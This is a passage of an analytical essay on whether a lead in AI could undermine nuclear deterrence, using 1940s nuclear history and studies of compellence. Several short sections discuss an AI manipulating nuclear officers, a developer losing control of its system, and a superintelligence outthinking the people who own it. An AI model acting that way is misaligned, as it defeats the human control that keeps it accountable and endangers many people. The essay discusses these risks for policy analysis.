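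These odds should deter most governments from planning an attack, but the other side may still fear one. Fearon thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike. A RAND paper made a similar point, according to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). It described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and gave more weight to the danger that AI would encourage people to take catastrophic risks. Horowitz (2026) adds that states that are less confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack seem more likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

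### Missile defence and the cost of weapons

The strongest recent argument that AI could undermine deterrence concerns cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, before the victim could fire on warning, and then intercept any missiles that survived.

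Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival still paid the old prices. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, weakening one of the moral barriers to launching it.

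The central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs US$1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs US$10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If the interceptor's price fell to US$100,000 and the missile's stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage.

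But that is a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the two weapons cost the same. If the rival also sent nine cheap decoys with each missile, and the defence couldn't tell them from the real warhead, stopping that warhead would take ten interceptors. Even at US$100,000 each, they would cost as much as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the remaining costs, which include materials, components and technicians' wages, would have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that components would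 also get cheaper, because much of their price covers design and testing, and that military products involve even more paperwork than commercial ones. Both points are reasonable, but a factor of ten still looks like the optimistic end of the range.

A leader that had outgrown its rival economically wouldn't need such a favourable cost ratio. With five times the output, it could pay twice as much for each interceptor as the rival paid for each missile and still win. The economic and military routes to dominance therefore reinforce each other. Fearon's claim that wealth gives no real advantage over a nuclear power holds only if the richer side can't end its vulnerability by spending more.

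Fearon argues that a rival can get around a missile shield. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state might also try to smuggle weapons into the leader's territory. Fearon replies "That would really be something" to the suggestion that AI would detect every such attempt. A better shield also gives rivals more reason to develop these alternatives.

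The rival would also have time to respond. The United States is already planning radar satellites and a space-based missile defence, but a force large enough for Pimpale's scenario would take years to build, and others would see it going into orbit. A lead of seven months would not be enough unless AI also made manufacturing far faster. In the meantime the rival could add missiles, copy the technology or, at worst, attack. Pimpale accepts that the rival could keep up in the short term by building more weapons, but expects it to run out of money first.

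### Disabling command systems and leaders

A leader in AI might try to prevent retaliation by cutting the links between a government and its nuclear forces, rather than by attacking the weapons. If it succeeded, the missiles might not be launched.

Fearon points out that the effect would probably be temporary. Engineers would start restoring the links at once, so the leader would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. States can also air-gap their most important systems, keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. Fearon says nuclear systems must already be largely air-gapped, and that a greater threat from AI would justify doing this much more thoroughly.

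Isolation can't be complete, because somebody has to be able to send the order to launch. Fearon suggests protecting that order with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an encrypted message reveals nothing about its content, however powerful the eavesdropper's computer, if the key is truly random, as long as the message and never reused. The codes would protect an order from being read or convincingly forged if they stay secret and officers use them properly, but they wouldn't stop an enemy from jamming the signal. A government can prepare for jamming by authorising officers in advance to launch if they lose contact, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system.

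People are harder to isolate than computers. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in a nuclear command system, or even a country's leaders, and admits to not knowing what could be done about it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues on AI systems that persuade people better than human experts do. Making an officer ignore an order in wartime is much harder than winning an argument, and many nuclear procedures require more than one person. But manipulating people depends less than the other routes to dominance on hardware that takes years to build, so it deserves more attention than it gets.

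### What changed in 2026

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest test of hacking ability so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

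According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about US$50 of computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in response that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

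The test had limits that matter for military systems. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A nuclear command system has people guarding it, uses unusual equipment and is largely cut off from the internet, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could break into one. The result does weaken any argument that assumes hacking will remain slow, expensive work for a few experts, and it shows how quickly judgements about what AI can't do may go out of date.

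Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret.

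The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American military and intelligence communications, had already reacted on 2 December, advising operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of decrypting it later. Some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This is a particular problem for armed forces, which keep equipment for decades.

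Under American law, computers used for military command or built into weapons are national security systems, so the discovery may matter to some nuclear forces. No public information shows which ones, if any. Reading a rival's messages could help a leader in AI find the rival's submarines or learn its plans, but it would not disable any missiles. If launch orders rely on random codes that officers use only once, a weakness in internet cryptography would not reveal those codes.

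A state that kept such a discovery secret might have months to use it. Two companies made discoveries of this kind independently, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in early 2026, though it doesn't assume they will match the most recent jumps. Months could be long enough to do serious damage, but only if the state was ready to act as soon as it made the discovery.

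### Limits on a superintelligence

Most arguments for deterrence rely on known sensors, weapons and methods of deception. A superintelligence might find something that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons and suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues say that people who ask whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

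Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they play. For any proposed defence, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. Fearon argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary, rather than to race for a power too great to trust any government with.

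Fearon also tries to identify limits on any intelligence. It could not break the laws of physics. It could not predict a general's line of attack before the order goes out if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it foresee events that depend on countless small interactions, such as whether two countries will be at war in several years. Some of these limits help a state hide its weapons. If a launcher moves at random among 100 shelters, an attacker that can't see it has to hit all 100. But moving at random doesn't hide the launcher from a satellite while it is on the move, so Fearon's limits protect only what the leader in AI can't observe.

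Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right, and Fearon's analysis can't estimate the likelihood of methods that nobody has conceived. But they give no reason to think such a method is likely, or that the leader would find it before a rival did. The Aztec comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Spanish were helped by smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, and the Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain.

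The argument that a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent through powers we can't foresee also weakens the case for racing to build one. If it could outthink people as easily as people outthink gorillas, it could outthink the generals who own it too. The more inventive it would have to be to defeat the deterrent, the less reason they have to expect that they could control it.

### What a lead could do without disarming anyone

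Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though some have an ally that does. A leader in AI could threaten countries with neither, much as a great power could threaten weaker states before 1945. It might still win limited wars against nuclear powers. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and expects that the first army to exploit AI well will have similar chances to seize or hold marginal territory. If China gained the lead, it could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

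Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must cross open ground in view of better sensors and weapons. Hacking might also discourage war, since generals who suspect an enemy has hacked their computers can't be sure a complicated operation will work. Both arguments are weaker while only one side has the technology. A country that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling an enemy's communications would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time.

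Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of subnuclear dominance includes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Fearon would answer that the victim could threaten nuclear retaliation, which is believable if the attack endangers the country's survival. The same threat is much less believable in a dispute over fishing rights, a trade rule or an uninhabited island. The country leading in AI could therefore gain a great deal of power by winning a long series of disputes, none of them worth a nuclear war to the loser. But the rival would notice the pattern and might risk war over a smaller issue than the leading country expected.

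## What the nuclear monopoly and the spread of nuclear weapons show

The United States built the atomic bomb first, yet it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, let alone the rest of the world. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949. That lead of more than 49 months was about seven times the average American lead over Chinese AI models. The United States also had by far the largest economy in the world, while the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

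Critics of the first-mover argument can fairly cite this history. Its defenders can reply that the early bombs were too few to give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States chose not to use the advantage it had. Both replies have some merit.

### What the monopoly amounted to

The political scientist Paul Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, reproduces an estimate of the American stockpile in these years.

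| Year | Nuclear warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The bombs were hard to deliver. Until 1948 only the B-29 bomber could carry them, and the air force had about 30 to 35 B-29s modified to do so, which needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so the whole stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, later that year and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target. In 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres from the target, too far for a bomb of the Hiroshima type to be effective.

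War planners took little account of this. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a 1947 plan called Broiler, which called for bombers to drop 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven bombs on Moscow, and to repeat the attack if necessary. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept its secrets even from most of the military. Their information about targets was often out of date, and some B-29 crews would not have had enough fuel to return.

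The Soviet Union was much stronger on the ground. Its army had about 175 divisions and could have expanded to 320 within a month of mobilising. In March 1949 the Western powers could have fielded about ten against them. According to a policy paper that President Harry Truman approved in November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat to Britain and Egypt and bomb Soviet industry while raising an army to retake Europe. They did not expect the bombing alone to win the war.

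The Soviet Union therefore had a deterrent of sorts without nuclear weapons. Although it could not reach American cities, it could occupy the countries the United States most wanted to protect. A country that leads in AI might face a similar problem if its rival could seize an ally or the factories that make its chips.

The stockpile figures also show that a monopoly and a large advantage need not come at the same time. The number of American warheads grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, so American nuclear forces were much stronger in the year the monopoly ended than they had been when no other country had nuclear weapons.

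### How long Americans thought they had

American officials and scientists mostly expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Made in | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years later, if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years late |
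| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years later | Nearly two years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About two years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 | At least two and a half years late |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly four years late |

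Groves had more secret information than the other forecasters in the table, but his forecast was the worst. Few of the others knew, as he did, that an organisation under his control had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The shortage did slow the Soviet project, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it. Groves also thought that the ruined Soviet economy could not support such a large new industry. He did not allow for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of the country's other needs.

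Many other people said five years, and some kept saying so as the years passed. Gordin suspects that the estimate lasted because nobody specified whether it referred to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile large enough to use. He sees the same vagueness in forecasts of AGI.

Espionage shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, and several others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so the spies may have saved them about two years. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters did, but according to Gordin he seems not to have considered it in his forecast.

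The American government gave away useful information too. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem with the reactors that made plutonium. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed the difference.

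### Proposals to strike before the monopoly ended

A government that knows its lead will end has a reason to use it before then. In 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had also worked on the bomb, favoured attacking the Soviet Union without delay. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" By 1950 the American monopoly was over, but the Soviet Union still had very few bombs.

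Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led campaigns for nuclear disarmament, argued several times that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and threaten war if it refused. He hoped Stalin would give way, but thought the threat would be useless unless the United States was prepared to carry it out. He believed a war would be terrible while only one side had the bomb, but far worse once both did. He later denied having argued for threatening war, then confirmed that he had in a 1959 television interview.

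Suppose, for illustration, that a war in 1946 would have killed 20 million people and a later one would have killed 200 million. Attacking in 1946 would then have saved lives on average only if the chance of the later war was above 10 per cent, and many people at the time would have put it higher. But the calculation treats the deaths from attacking as certain and the benefit as permanent, although a defeated Soviet Union could have started building again unless somebody occupied it. It also depends on a probability that nobody knew how to estimate. The later war has not happened in the eight decades since. That doesn't prove it was unlikely, but it should make anyone cautious about killing millions of people because of such a forecast.

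Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. The air force could not have defeated the Soviet Union with a single attack in the 1940s, and the Soviet army would probably have taken Western Europe in response. Forecasts that the Soviet Union was years away from a bomb made the question look less urgent than it was. Many officials also thought that an unprovoked attack would be wrong. NSC-68, an influential strategy paper of April 1950, rejected the idea on practical and moral grounds. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace that August, the administration disowned the speech.

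Weakness and restraint both held the United States back, and it is hard to separate their effects. The early 1950s suggest that restraint mattered. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 warheads, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, but it did not attack. At least in this case, the leader chose to use less of its power than the first-mover argument assumes. But this was the choice of one democracy, and Stalin might have chosen differently if he had built the bomb first.

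### Soviet caution and the Berlin blockade

A monopoly might also bring influence without a war. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the last land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States, Britain and France were about to create a West German state, and Stalin wanted to stop them. The United States was then the only nuclear power, and the Soviet bomb was still a year away, which makes the monopoly look worthless.

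Avey thinks the American nuclear monopoly had some effect on the Berlin blockade, because the Soviet Union could have gone much further. Soviet forces did not seriously interfere with the Western aircraft that flew supplies into the city. They could have jammed the aircraft's radar, but Soviet officers kept working with their Western counterparts to manage the air routes. The Soviets also let food and coal enter western Berlin from their zone, and they made no preparations for a wider war. In May 1949 the Soviet Union lifted the blockade without stopping the creation of a West German state. It had backed down in earlier disputes too. In 1945 Stalin dropped a request for an occupation zone in Japan, and in 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits.

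Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves, but he privately told his scientists, "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us." The diplomat Andrei Gromyko recalled that the Soviet general staff worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to the country's main cities.

Avey acknowledges there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the American bomb in their decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons for caution, including a devastated country and the size of American industry. The one American attempt at a nuclear signal was weak. The United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet leadership probably knew it.

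The monopoly may also have made Stalin more stubborn. At a conference in September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate him. By December, Zaidi and Dafoe write, Byrnes had realised that the bomb was not helping in negotiations. Holloway concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. This fits the events well, since the bomb may have helped to keep Soviet forces out of new territory but did not get them out of Eastern Europe.

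### Do nuclear weapons help states get their way?

Strategists distinguish deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from doing something, from compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent give something up or change its behaviour. A country that hoped to dominate others would need compellence.

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examine 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. Countries made some of these threats jointly, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. They count a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

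| Challenger | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 16% |
| All others | 33% |

After accounting for conventional strength, the stakes and several other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimate that threats succeed 29 per cent of the time when the challenger has nuclear weapons and 41 per cent when it doesn't. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data show that nuclear weapons don't noticeably help, but not that they make threats less effective. The likely reasons are that a bomb can't seize territory or free hostages, and that using one over anything less than survival would do the user too much harm. Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Iran did not release its American hostages in 1979 although the United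 States had nuclear weapons too.

Nuclear powers do not appear to pick harder fights than other challengers. Only 51 per cent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states care about most, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. The data also omit any successes in which a weak country gave in before anyone threatened it. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this with a model that estimates both whether a threat occurs and whether it works, and the result hardly changed.

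Kroenig (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He argues that the side with more warheads would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can accept a greater risk of one, which makes the other side more likely to back down. In his 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal won more often.

In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the 52 observations came from only 20 crises. Kroenig had entered each crisis as a victory for one side and again as a defeat for the other. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over an alliance that included the United States, which had more warheads than the Soviet Union. Kroenig counted this as four observations in favour of superiority, because the Soviet Union had more warheads than Britain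 or France. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took account of alliances, the effect disappeared.

In the same debate, Kroenig (2013) called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results "bizarre" because some of their models implied that weaker states make more effective threats. They replied that weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as protecting their reputation. That explains why strength might not make a state's threats more effective, but it is less convincing as a reason why weakness would.

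Later work has mostly contradicted Kroenig's findings. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and linked success to a secure second strike rather than a larger arsenal. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* describes another reanalysis, which found little sign that the nuclear balance affected either crises or compellent threats. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent.

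*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that a vastly weaker state will usually give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would threaten its existence. The crises that do happen therefore involve unusually determined weak states, and superiority seems useless in them. If this is right, a country far behind in AI should worry, because a very large lead could be most effective in disputes that end before they become crises, and historians' lists of crises leave those out.

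Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that both camps study threats by nuclear-armed states, though most of those threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and count three as plausible successes: the United States against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet threat against China in 1969. With so few cases, the record is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

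*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, like the paper's earlier version, also distinguishes expected threats from surprises. A state that enters a crisis knowing that its opponent has the bomb has already decided to accept the danger, so it learns nothing new from the size of the opponent's arsenal. But if it first learns of the weapon during the conflict, it has to reconsider, as Japan did. Japan was already losing, and the Soviet Union declared war on it in the same week, so the bomb's effect is uncertain.

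An unexpected leap in AI would resemble the surprise case, at least for the first few weeks. One weakness that Sechser and Fuhrmann identify in nuclear weapons is that a bomb destroys what its owner wants to take. Hacking or AI-guided drones, however, could help a country free hostages or occupy an island without flattening it. The record of nuclear coercion is therefore better evidence against using AI to threaten mass destruction than against using it in smaller, more believable ways.

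### One, few or many

If a monopoly is dangerous, it might be safer for several countries to have the technology. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, argued for this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He wrote that states start wars when they expect to win without unbearable losses, and that they often misjudge their chances. In his view, nuclear weapons make this mistake less likely, because even a leader who is bad at judging armies can see what one bomb would do to the capital. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack if some of it might survive one. Waltz thought new nuclear states would be as cautious as the old ones, since their rulers also want to stay alive and in power.

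Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in print for years, replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes their leaders neither want nor hear about. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more trouble of this kind, because many would have less money for safeguards and weaker civilian control over their armies. He also thought their officers might favour a preventive attack on a neighbour before it had the bomb.

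The history since then partly supports both Waltz and Sagan. No nuclear state has used the bomb against another, as Waltz would predict. But India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and attacked each other again in May 2025. The accidents Sagan described also show that the peace depended partly on luck.

Waltz's argument about deterrence doesn't transfer well to AI. Deterrence requires an identifiable attacker who fears retaliation. A government may not know who launched an AI-run cyberattack, and if a developer loses control of its own system, there is nobody to deter. Waltz's case against monopoly transfers better, because he distrusted any great power without rivals able to balance it, and the only holder of a superintelligence would have no such rivals.

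Sagan's argument applies more directly, because each additional developer is another organisation that can make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is about 10 per cent with one developer, 39 per cent with five and 99 per cent with 50. The risk would be lower if developers learned from one another's near misses and higher if they cut corners to keep up.

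These considerations favour a few holders over many. The choice between a few and one is harder, since a single developer would have the fewest accidents but could abuse its power most easily. How many organisations build the system and how many control it are separate questions. One laboratory that answered to several governments would keep the number of developers low without giving any one country sole control. The United States considered such an arrangement in 1946.

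### The failure of international control

In March 1946, a State Department committee completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report with the help of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed a United Nations agency called the Atomic Development Authority. The committee thought that inspectors alone could not stop governments from cheating, so the authority would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and reactor that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power plants with fuel that the authority had made unsuitable for weapons, although making such fuel later proved technically impossible.

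The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no single country would have all of them. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but only after the authority existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch revised it to return mining and refining to private companies, demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its uranium before the United States gave up anything important. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both first.

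Gromyko answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the negotiations. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko later wrote that neither Stalin nor Truman would have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Whichever side acted first would also have been vulnerable while it waited for the other. Inflated forecasts made an agreement even harder to reach. Many American officials believed that the United States would have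 the only bombs for years and could stay ahead afterwards, so they saw little reason to offer much. If a leader in AI overestimates its lead in the same way, it may also miss the best time to negotiate.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

After 1949 most experts expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, recounts that President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. A month earlier Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. China and Israel acquired them by then, India and South Africa did later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. South Africa has since dismantled its six bombs. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

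The forecasters had assumed that a country able to build the bomb would. As Robichaud explains, most governments that considered building one decided the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and other countries worked to preserve that balance. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up the idea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a vague promise of disarmament from the nuclear powers. After India's test in 1974, the countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed on export controls. Governments that cheated risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

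Shame also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki made them repellent to many people, and 191 countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Robichaud thinks the norm against these weapons may have done more than any formal measure.

The regime failed to stop countries that already had the bomb from building more. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. The regime also took three decades and several shocks to become strong. Robichaud finds this encouraging, since weak rules on AI could also become stronger. But governments may not have three decades to strengthen rules on AI, and the shock that persuades them to act could be one they can't recover from.

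The history of nuclear weapons is also evidence against the claim that powerful technologies always spread. Governments chose to limit the spread of these weapons, and they could do so because they had something physical to control.

### How far the comparison goes

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the 1940s for lessons about AI, list many ways nuclear weapons and AI differ. The table combines several of their points with others from the history above.

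| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Large numbers of advanced chips |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material and assembly | Software copies in minutes, but needs chips to run |
| Civilian value | Small in the 1940s, later mainly electricity and medicine | Already large, in many industries |
| Tests | Explosions that other countries can detect | Work inside a data centre |
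| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Independent action | None | Can plan and carry out tasks |

Chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, and Robichaud points out that the large computing centres needed for training can be found and watched. But uranium had few other uses in 1945, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a translation service. A monopoly on chips could also end, as Groves's monopoly on known uranium did when other people found more, because a country that can't buy advanced chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

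Easy copying would help both the leader and its rivals. A thief who stole a model's weights would get more than Fuchs could pass on, because Soviet engineers had to build an entire industry before they could use his information. The leader would benefit because a company with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a new model on the first day, whereas the United States took three years to go from two bombs to 50. A monopoly on AI might therefore be shorter than the nuclear one but have a greater effect while it lasted.

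Advanced AI is harder to give up than nuclear weapons because it also has civilian uses. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power and lost no ordinary trade, but giving up advanced AI might mean losing medicines, scientific discoveries and income as well as weapons. A general ban on advanced AI would therefore be much harder to defend than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and harder to maintain.

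The difference in tests matters most when the leading developer wants to keep its progress secret. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet bomb within days, and Truman announced the test less than a month after it took place. An AI model that passes some threshold leaves no such trace outside the data centre, so rivals may have to guess whether it has happened.

Private ownership changes who has to agree to decisions about a technology. Truman could decide what happened to the American bombs because the government owned them, and he kept them out of military hands in peacetime. A president who wanted to put advanced AI under international control would first have to obtain it from companies with shareholders, foreign customers and lawyers. However, several companies within one country can compete with and expose one another, a check the wartime bomb project did not face.

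Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it has an assured ability to retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. That gives competitors less reason to settle for a particular level of capability.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a bomb can't act on its own. During the Berlin blockade, Truman could leave the whole American arsenal in storage and know that it would still be there, unchanged, when the crisis ended. He only had to trust the people who handled the weapons. An AI system kept in storage gives its owner no advantage. To gain anything from it, the owner has to let it work and rely on it to keep following instructions.

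## How belief in a decisive advantage drives a race

A government that expects the first superintelligence to determine who dominates the world will act on that expectation even if it is wrong. The fictional defence ministry would have dropped its approvals even if the rival it feared had been two years behind. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could start a war even if no AI could carry one out.

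### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

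A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

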